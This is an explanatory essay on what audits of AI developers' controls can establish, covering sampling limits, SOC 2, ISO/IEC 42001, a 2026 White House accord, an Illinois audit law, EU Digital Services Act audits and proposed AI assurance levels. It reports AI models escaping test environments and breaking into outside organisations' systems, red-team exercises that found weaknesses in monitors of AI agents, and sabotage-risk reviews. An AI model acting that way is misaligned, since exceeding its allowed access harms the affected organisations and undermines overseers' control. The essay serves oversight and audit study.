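# What audits of AI controls can and cannot establish

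## What a control is and what an audit reports on

A control is a rule, procedure or technical safeguard that a company uses to prevent, detect or correct a specified failure. At an AI developer, controls might include a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon and a rule that two engineers must approve any change to the filter. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Companies have paid outsiders to audit their accounts for more than a century, and many now pay them to audit data security too. In September 2026, six American technology companies promised at the White House to pay outsiders to audit the controls on their most capable AI models.

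People disagree about how much a reader can infer from a favourable audit report. Few doubt that a competent auditor can find out whether a control exists and whether staff carried it out during a past period. The disagreement is about incentives, meaning the rewards, penalties, targets and deadlines that make one course of action more attractive than another. Some think an audit can tell outsiders something about these incentives, and about whether managers will keep to a control when doing so means missing a launch date. Others think an audit cannot do this, or that auditors should not attempt it.

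### The parts of an audit

An audit involves three parties. The audited company runs the controls and holds the evidence. The auditor examines the evidence and writes the report. The readers, who may be customers, investors, regulators or the company's own board, rely on the report because they cannot inspect the controls themselves. A company can also use its own staff as auditors, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders tend not to find such internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

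Their chapter also cites a definition of auditing as checking an organisation's "past or present behavior" against standards set beforehand. The auditor therefore needs a standard before starting, and the finding concerns what the organisation has done. Any view about what it will do next is the reader's own inference.

The standards are the audit's criteria, and they may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy. An auditor can determine whether a company followed its written release policy for every model it released between January and June, but not whether a model is safe until someone has defined what counts as safe. At AI developers, the criteria are most likely to be the company's own, often set out in a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company with an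 undemanding policy can therefore get a clean report (one with no failures in it) by following that policy.

Evidence can be a document, a computer log, an interview, or the auditor's own observation of staff at work. A log that nobody at the company can edit is stronger evidence than a manager's recollection. Some developers may have little of either. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which many developers, moving fast and working on several projects at once, treat documentation as "time-consuming, optional, and unnecessary". Where nobody kept a record, an auditor often cannot say whether the control worked.

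An audit's scope is the set of systems, model versions, sites, risks and dates it covers. If the scope includes only the publicly released version of a model in the first half of the year, the report provides no evidence about the copy that the company's engineers were using in-house.

The auditor then gives a conclusion with a level of assurance, which is the degree of confidence the auditor means the conclusion to give. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Limited assurance is lower, because the auditor does less work and relies more on asking questions than on checking the answers. Accountants word the first as a positive statement and the second as a double negative. A full audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, so it concludes that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts give a fair picture. In a review of half-year accounts, which gives limited assurance, the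 auditor concludes that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

An auditor who checks more cases is less likely to miss a problem. Suppose a control runs thousands of times a quarter and staff skip it 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 25 cases at random has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of seeing no lapse. With 60 cases, the chance drops to about 5%. If neither finds a lapse, both auditors can truthfully report no exceptions, and a reader who skips the description of the work would think the two reports equally good. No fixed number of cases separates the two levels of assurance; auditors set the sample according to the risk.

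### Four questions about a release gate

A developer might use a release gate, a control that bars it from releasing a new model until staff have finished a list of named tests and the safety lead has signed off.

A reader might want to know four things about the gate: whether it exists; whether its design is sound, meaning that carrying it out as written would achieve its purpose; whether it operated, meaning that staff carried it out as designed throughout the period; and whether the people in charge have reason to keep it working. Each question requires different evidence.

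| Question | Document | Record | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The release policy, with its date and the name of whoever approved it | The setting in the deployment software that blocks a release without a signature | A release engineer, who shows the step on screen |
| Is its design sound? | The list of tests, with the result that stops a release | The list of accounts with power to bypass the signature | The testers, on which dangers their tests would miss |
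| Did it operate? | The test reports for each model | The log of releases in the period, with the time of each test and signature | Staff who worked on a release, on what they did that week |
| Do the people in charge have reason to keep it working? | Bonus plans and the safety lead's terms of employment | Minutes of meetings at which the gate threatened a launch date | The safety lead, on what happened after the last refusal |

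Checking that a control exists is the easiest part of an audit and the least informative. It still takes some care, because a policy that someone drafted but nobody adopted is not a control. The auditor therefore asks for the date and the approval, and looks at the software.

The gate as worded above has a design flaw, because it requires staff to finish the tests but does not require the model to pass them. A model that failed every test could be released with the safety lead's signature without breaking the rule. The wording also leaves unclear whether "release" includes a preview for selected customers, and who signs when the safety lead is on leave. An auditor can find such gaps by reading the policy closely and following one model through the whole process. Judging whether the tests could catch a dangerous model is harder and requires knowledge of AI testing as well as auditing.

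For operation, suppose the company released twelve models in the half-year, few enough for the auditor to check them all. The auditor should take the list of releases from the deployment log, not from the safety team, because a release that skipped the gate would be missing from the safety team's files. If eleven signatures came before release and one came two days after, the auditor reports an exception. The log alone does not show why that signature was late. The safety lead may have agreed by phone and signed later, or an executive may have ordered the launch and the signature followed. The second case would be management override, in which senior people set aside a control they are responsible for upholding.

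Incentives that affect whether the gate keeps working can also leave traces in documents. If the head of product earns a bonus for launching by June and also sets the safety lead's pay, both facts are on paper, and an auditor could report them. The documents don't show what either person would do if a model failed a test in late May, or what either intends, which others can only infer from their words and conduct. A log with all twelve signatures in order would look the same whether the managers respected the gate or none of the twelve models gave anyone cause to refuse.

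### Auditing a control and testing a model

In AI, however, "audit" often means testing a system and reporting how it behaves. Verma and colleagues give as one example an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica analysed the program's scores and found racial bias against defendants of colour. Its finding was about the program, not about any procedures the maker had for checking it.

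Developers and outside testers do similar work on new models, usually called evaluation. They set the model tasks and measure, for instance, whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice grow a pathogen. The result is a fact about the model, whereas an audit of a control produces a fact about the company. A company's controls can be good while its model is dangerous, or the reverse. A developer may follow its release gate exactly and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed, while another may have no gate and release a harmless model.

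Auditing and evaluation overlap at the gate because the tests are part of the control. An auditor checks whether staff ran the named tests on the version that the company then released, and whether the reported scores match the raw results. An evaluator tries to find out what the model can do. Someone who reruns a few of the tests to check the scores is doing some of both, but should make clear in the report whether the conclusion is about how staff carried out the control or about what the model can do.

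### The White House accord

These distinctions have become pressing because the largest American developers are now hiring auditors under a document that makes few such distinctions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out, "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI, so the commitments apply to present models, not to a future system.

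The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" sets out four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording.

1. Each company puts in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into systems.
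2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

Of the four questions, the outside auditor mainly addresses the one about operation. "As intended" could be read generously to include design, since a gate that cannot stop a dangerous model is hardly working as intended. But the auditor would then be judging the design against the company's own intention, and under the accord no outsider has the job of saying whether the controls are "robust". The board committee comes closest to the question of incentives, because directors can ask why a launch went ahead,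 but the auditor has no stated role there. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also combines the two kinds of work that the previous paragraphs distinguished, and the accord does not specify who may do either.

According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the declaration states that the four layers together will give customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. The auditor will not be able to claim that much, because the auditor reports on the controls. To conclude from that report that the technology is working as intended, readers must assume that the controls are good enough.

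The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, although Illinois has its own audit law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts differing reactions that day. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

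The accord followed a series of failures. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models started hacking outside systems. If that is right, someone at OpenAI had seen the danger, and the failure was in how its leaders responded. An audit that checked only whether staff had carried out the detection procedures might have found nothing wrong.

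The September text set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX replaces xAI on the December list; Musk runs both. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

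Companies must hire the auditor a month before they need to have the minimum standards, which is a little odd because those standards are the natural criteria for the audit. This need not prevent an audit, since auditors spend the early weeks of a job planning, and a company's existing safety framework could serve as the criteria in the meantime. But it does limit what the first reports can contain. An auditor can review the past record of a control that a company already runs. But a control that starts on 31 January will not have six months of operation to review until the end of July, and a report before then could cover very little beyond the control's existence and design.

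## The case for confining audits to controls and evidence

Most auditors of controls want to keep managers' motives out of their opinions. In their view, an opinion is worth paying for because evidence can settle every statement in it. An auditor can find out whether two engineers approved a change to a safety filter and show the log entry to anyone who doubts it, but nobody can inspect a chief executive's commitment to safety in that way. So the auditor should report on how the company designed its controls and whether staff carried them out, and leave readers to judge the people in charge.

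Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar argument about the White House accord. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. She objects that the accord does not settle what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and an outside check on the auditors' own work. Her list does not include management's motives. Schellman sells this kind of assurance and would gain from rules that required it, but the argument for a narrow opinion does not depend on who makes it.

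The main strength of confining audits to controls and evidence is that someone else can check the auditor's work. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, read auditors' files to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the board's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases of firms gathering too little evidence than its 2024 inspections did. An inspector can check a count of 60 approvals by repeating it, which isn't possible with an auditor's impression that the executives seemed sincere.

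Auditors also have no standard for how much a manager must care about safety. Two competent auditors could read the same minutes and form opposite impressions of an executive, and neither could prove the other wrong.

An audit loses less than it might seem by leaving out motives. When a safety lead signs two days late, the auditor can report the due date and the signing date without settling the reason for the delay. The company cannot easily dispute the dates, and its board can ask for the reason. An auditor who had to explain the delay would be accusing or excusing a particular person, and the company's lawyers would fight over the wording. Praising managers is riskier still, because the company would put the praise in its press release ahead of anything the auditor had tested.

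Critics may object that managers might respect a control only until it becomes burdensome, which is when outsiders most want to know what managers will do. Defenders of the narrow opinion can accept this, but would answer that directors and regulators can ask about motives, with powers that auditors lack, and that an auditor's guess would add little. That answer is persuasive if directors or regulators do ask. It also slightly oversimplifies what auditors do, since the standards for auditing accounts require them to consider fraud and management override of controls.

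### How an engagement runs

Here is roughly how an auditor would test the rule that two engineers must approve any change to the biological-weapons filter.

The company first writes a system description, in which management lists the services, software, staff and controls in scope. Management usually adds a signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls worked. Auditors of online platforms in Europe work from a similar document. For example, Google (2025) included a management statement in the audit report on its Play app store for June 2024 to May 2025. Such a statement gives the auditor a definite claim to test and makes omissions easier to spot. If business customers can reach the same model through an unfiltered route, management must either add that route to the description or state that the audit excludes it.

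The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one change to the filter from the engineer's proposal to the live service and asking each person involved to show what they did. One case is weak evidence about the others, but auditors often learn from it that staff work differently from the description. For instance, an engineer may mention that urgent fixes go live immediately and get their second approval the next morning.

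The auditor then tests the design by asking whether the rule would stop a harmful change if everyone followed it. Can an engineer approve their own change from a second account? Can an administrator switch the requirement off? Do the approvers see how the altered filter performs on test prompts, or only the code? If both approvers report to the manager who wants the change, the auditor can name that as a weakness without forming an opinion about the manager. If the design is unsound, the auditor will often stop there, since it matters little whether staff followed a rule that could not work.

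For a sound design, the auditor goes on to test operation, and has four ways of gathering evidence:

- **Inquiry** means asking staff what they do. It is the weakest of the four, and auditors do not rely on it alone.
- **Observation** means watching an engineer handle an approval. It covers one afternoon, and people take more care with an auditor at their desk.
- **Inspection** means reading records. The auditor might draw 60 changes at random from the deployment log and look for two approvals dated before each release.
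- **Re-performance** means carrying out the control independently. In a test copy of the system, the auditor could submit a harmless change with only one approval and see whether the software blocks it.

When ordinary software enforces a rule, auditors may re-perform the control once and then check who could have changed its settings during the period. Unlike people, such software mostly behaves the same way from day to day if its settings stay the same. This approach works for the approval rule, but not for the filter if the filter is an AI model, because a small rewording of a request can change how the model responds.

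Suppose 59 of the 60 changes had both approvals and the other had only one. The auditor records an exception, asks for an explanation, and checks whether another control, such as a daily alert to the security team, would have caught the change. Management can usually add a response, which the auditor includes in the report but does not vouch for.

The opinion comes last and takes one of four forms. An unqualified opinion is favourable without reservations. A qualified opinion is favourable except on a point that the auditor names, and an adverse opinion means that the problems are too serious or widespread for a qualified one. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. One exception in 60 may well leave the opinion unqualified, so someone who reads only the opinion page can miss the exception.

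### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

American technology companies mostly buy this procedure as a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report contains an opinion on the system description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, six to twelve months according to the AI vendor Fini, and lists each test with its result. A company could get a Type 1 report within weeks of switching on its controls, and a customer could not learn from it whether staff kept using them.

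An AI developer's clean SOC 2 report mainly covers how the developer protects its systems and its customers' data. None of the five SOC 2 subjects concerns whether a model can help someone make a weapon. An auditor could apply the same procedure to other criteria, including a developer's safety framework, if they were clear enough to test against.

The SOC 2 criteria also cover the character of the people in charge. They include a commitment to integrity and ethical values, which auditors check by inspecting a code of conduct, staff signatures, and records of what happened to people who broke the code. That is probably the best an evidence-bound audit can do, but managers with no such commitment could produce all of those documents.

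The AICPA is revising the criteria and will accept comments on its draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Its standards board is also rewriting the rules accountants follow in these engagements. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) describes the proposed rules as stronger on evidence and risk assessment, but the board had not finalized them by late August. Reports from 2026 and 2028 may therefore have the same name but rest on different amounts of work.

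ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the roles, policies and routines an organisation uses to handle AI risk. A certification body checks that the system exists and works, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and reviews part of the system each year. Assessors check whether the company identifies risks, assigns them to someone and follows up, but they do not set how much risk it may accept. A developer could identify a serious danger, record a decision to accept it and keep its certificate. The public usually sees only the certificate, whereas a customer given a SOC 2 report can read the individual tests, normally after signing a confidentiality agreement.

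In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. According to Schellman's account of how certification works, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and reports on it. AIUC tests the agent on thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter.

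This pairing partly fixes a weakness of SOC 2, because somebody tests the product as well as the procedures around it. Quarterly testing also suits AI better than an annual visit. Even so, a company that updates its agent every two weeks will ship about six versions between tests, and customers will use most of them before AIUC sees them. The company chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. AIUC's insurance business could make testing stricter or more lenient, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to test hard, but the same firm earns money from certificates.

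### What a sample can support

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a random sample has ruled out some failure rates and not others, and a short calculation shows which. Let p be the share of cases in which staff fail to carry out a control. The chance that n random tests all come up clean is (1 − p)^n. Auditors who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

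If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one failure. The result is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. The same reasoning gives a higher bound when the auditor finds one failure, as in the example of the 60 approvals.

| Random tests | Upper bound, no failures found | Upper bound, one failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
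| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

When a larger sample contains no failures, the bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the sample size, so an auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that staff skip a control no more than once in 1,000 times. Samples of 25 to 60 are common for controls that people carry out daily or more often. If engineers changed the filter 900 times in the period, about 100 of those changes could have lacked a second approval even if a sample of 25 showed no failures.

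The auditor can avoid this problem when a control leaves a computer record. A short program can compare all 900 changes with all the approvals in minutes, with no sampling error. AI developers keep a great many such records, which supports the case for confining audits to controls and evidence. But the program cannot tell whether the second engineer read the change before clicking "approve". To check that, the auditor has to look at cases one at a time, which means relying on small samples again.

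The arithmetic also holds only if the cases that matter resemble those in the sample, and for a filter they may not. If a filter blocked all 3,000 ordinary harmful requests in a test, that would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for similar requests. But someone who wants a weapon will search for wording that gets through and then use it every time. AIUC's hostile scenarios are a better guide to such attacks than ordinary traffic is, but they cover only the kinds of attack its testers thought of.

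When a developer uses a release gate eight times a year, the auditor can check all eight releases. If the tests and the signature came before the launch each time, the gate operated on every release that year, and no statistical bound applies.

A reader deciding whether to trust the ninth release is in a much weaker position. Even if each release is an independent draw from a process that never changes, eight clean results give a 95% upper bound on the gate's failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%, so the record cannot exclude a gate that fails almost one time in three. That assumption is hard to defend if the ninth release comes under new pressure, for example because a rival is launching the same week and the model has just failed a test. If none of the eight models failed a test, the audited year contains no case like this, and adding more releases without failures would not help.

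Supporters of the narrow opinion can also use this example. They can argue that the auditor knows what happened with the eight models and should report that without guessing about the ninth. The auditor could make the report more useful by including two facts from the log: how many of the eight models failed a test at first, and how long each launch was delayed as a result. A gate that once delayed a launch by three weeks has a better record than one that never delayed a launch.

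### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an audit of this type. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the laws of California and New York, which also impose transparency and safety duties on large developers but require no independent audit.

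The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds of incident include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control. Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later.

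Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

The auditor's report must cover, among other things:

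- whether the company "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, disclosure and audits;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible;
- the methods the auditor used and the nature of the information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations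 include skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, but the Attorney General could use it as a starting point.

Most of this fits the assurance profession's view closely. The auditor compares conduct with written requirements, reports deviations and shows the method. The Act does not define "substantially complied", so auditors will have to decide for themselves how many steps a company can miss and still pass. The Act also sets no minimum standard of safety. A framework has to describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities and responds to them, but the company decides what to write.

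Limits on access could weaken this case. For security reasons, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. These precautions are reasonable for the most sensitive material, but they would leave less in the auditor's file for a second auditor to check, and the chance for such a check was the best argument for confining the opinion to evidence.

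The law goes beyond records of controls in two places. An assessment of whether senior staff are "empowered" could stop at job descriptions or also cover what happened the last time one of them said no. The section that the auditor has to check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Read literally, this could require an auditor who found a false statement to consider whether the company believed it, which is a question of intent. The legislators probably did not have that in mind, and the Attorney General seems better placed to investigate intent.

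### What auditors have found under the Digital Services Act

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois Act. The nearest large body of evidence on whether company-paid auditors report failures comes from the European Union. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Zornetta (2026) presents the requirement as a response to platforms' reports about their own conduct, which nobody could verify and critics dismissed as public relations.

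Most audits under the Digital Services Act have ended in a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84% in the first round, published in 2024, and 83% (19 of 23 services) in the second. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of 19 services for 2024 by combining adverse and qualified opinions. In the second round, only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

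Auditors reached negative conclusions much less often on single obligations, at 11% in the first round and 6% in the second. These figures and the overall ones can both be right, because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The overall figure therefore shows that auditors do put failures in writing, but it gives very little information about how bad the failures were.

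Many of the audited duties were concrete. Platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the reports were negative on it. An auditor can test compliance by sampling complaints and checking what the platform replied and when. KPMG calls this substantive testing, as opposed to testing the controls that should produce the result. At the fashion retailer Zalando, auditors never found the controls sufficient to support an opinion. As auditing theory prescribes, they used substantive tests, alone or combined with tests of controls, and declined to conclude on some obligations for lack of evidence.

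The improvement from 11% to 6% is harder to interpret. Companies may have fixed problems after the first round, but four services were new in the second. Wikipedia had one of the most striking changes, going from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform, but this may be partly due to how KPMG counted them. Wikipedia's auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation within the article.

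X, formerly Twitter, complicates the headline number. In the second round, its auditor marked every obligation as positive, or positive with comments, but issued a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. Without X, the count is 18 of 22. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and a misleading system of verification badges, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The audit and the Commission's decision may cover different periods, since the Commission opened its case before that audit year began. Still, the Commission found serious breaches at a company whose auditor had reached no negative conclusion on any obligation.

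Auditors have also been much easier on duties that call for judgement. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections or to children. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found mostly positive opinions on these articles in the first round. Only X received any negative ones, and auditors declined to give an opinion on four providers that the Commission was investigating. Auditors checked whether a risk assessment process existed on paper, whether the platform had linked each risk to some countermeasure, and whether its documents broadly matched the law's formal requirements. The group's earlier post, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), criticises auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to examine systemic risks in depth.

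Auditors in Illinois will have to assess both kinds of duty. They can compare dates to check whether a developer published a change to its framework within 30 days, and the European record gives good reason to expect that they will catch late publication. Judging whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate is much closer to auditing compliance with Articles 34 and 35. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they can soften the commitments in them, whereas platforms cannot soften duties written by European legislators.

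## The case for auditing the company's decisions as well as its controls

A company can carry out all its controls and still make a dangerous decision. Suppose a developer's release gate works perfectly on the models it sells, but its managers have decided not to apply the gate to a stronger model that only their own engineers use. An auditor who checked the gate would find every required signature. People who want auditors to examine decisions think that much of the risk lies in choices like this one, and that auditors will miss it if they only check controls one by one.

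*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. It defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, all "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

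An audit of this kind goes further than an ordinary audit of controls. The auditor tests the company's claims, and so can examine the argument in a published risk report as well as the procedure that produced it. The auditor also checks the company against regulations and industry best practice, so a developer could not earn a clean report just by following its own undemanding policy.

Some of the 48 authors have a stake in the idea. Three work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports, and two work at AIUC, the certifier and insurer. The paper states that not every author endorses all of it.

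### Why the whole company

The paper's main concern is "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test the flagship product but miss a preview version with weaker filters that a few partners use. A finding might also be right on the day the audit ends and wrong a week later, after an engineer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software directs it through a long series of small steps.

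Information security belongs in the audit for a similar reason. A developer can protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) somewhere much easier to break into. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

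The paper includes internal use because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, and because outsiders usually don't know which models a company runs internally. Some evidence suggests that controls on internal use need outside testing. METR's *Updates* list two exercises from 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a developer, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities each time. An auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to test either system.

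Brundage and colleagues point out that managers can press a safety team to test less or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They want auditors to read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with their superiors, and then to ask people in different departments how decisions are made in practice. They also think that an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what incentives the writer faced, can better judge how far to trust it. People disagree about whether auditors can find good evidence about incentives.

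Someone who prefers narrow audits could accept much of this and add the preview version, the storage of the weights and the in-house models to the list of controls. That would deal with most of the paper's examples, but not with the choice of what goes on the list. In an ordinary engagement, management writes the system description, and an auditor who doesn't see the rest of the company may not notice what management left out. This is the paper's best argument for looking at the whole company, although doing so requires auditors to interpret interviews and motives, which defenders of narrow audits want to avoid.

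### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits could cover all of this, so the paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at higher levels cost more and leave the reader with less to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception it would withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | No deliberate concealment |
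| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Selective reporting of test results, but not lasting concealment or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
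| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the computing hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Determined cheating with ample resources, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Suppose an executive presses the safety lead to approve a model that has failed a test. An AAL-1 auditor might find the dangerous ability by testing the model, but would learn about the approval mainly from management. The paper's sample conclusion for this level covers only the system, stating that in three weeks the auditors found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The authors concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

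An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, read the release records and interview people in several departments. The auditor would then have a fair chance of finding the failed test, unless staff had agreed to hide it. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that auditors reproduced the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

At AAL-3, the auditor could read the executive's messages to the safety lead and review the decision before the launch. The company could not pay this auditor directly, and any material change to the company's systems would automatically weaken its certification.

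AAL-4 accounts for the possibility that a company expects all this and trains the model on hidden hardware. The authors borrow the idea from arms control and think a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it. Most of what AAL-4 adds is technology for finding hidden computing, which would do little to help auditors learn what was said in a corridor. For that, they would depend on interviews and on the whistleblower rewards the authors propose.

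For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, counting a company as leading if one of its systems came within three months of the best during the past year. They set no later requirement, but they want the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 and then AAL-4 so that both are ready if the risks make them necessary. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

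Neither of the levels they recommend today would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditor. An AAL-2 report would be good evidence about carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but the reader would still have to assume the company was broadly honest.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

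METR's May 2026 review was more critical. It covered the section on automated research, meaning research done by an AI model instead of people, in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6.

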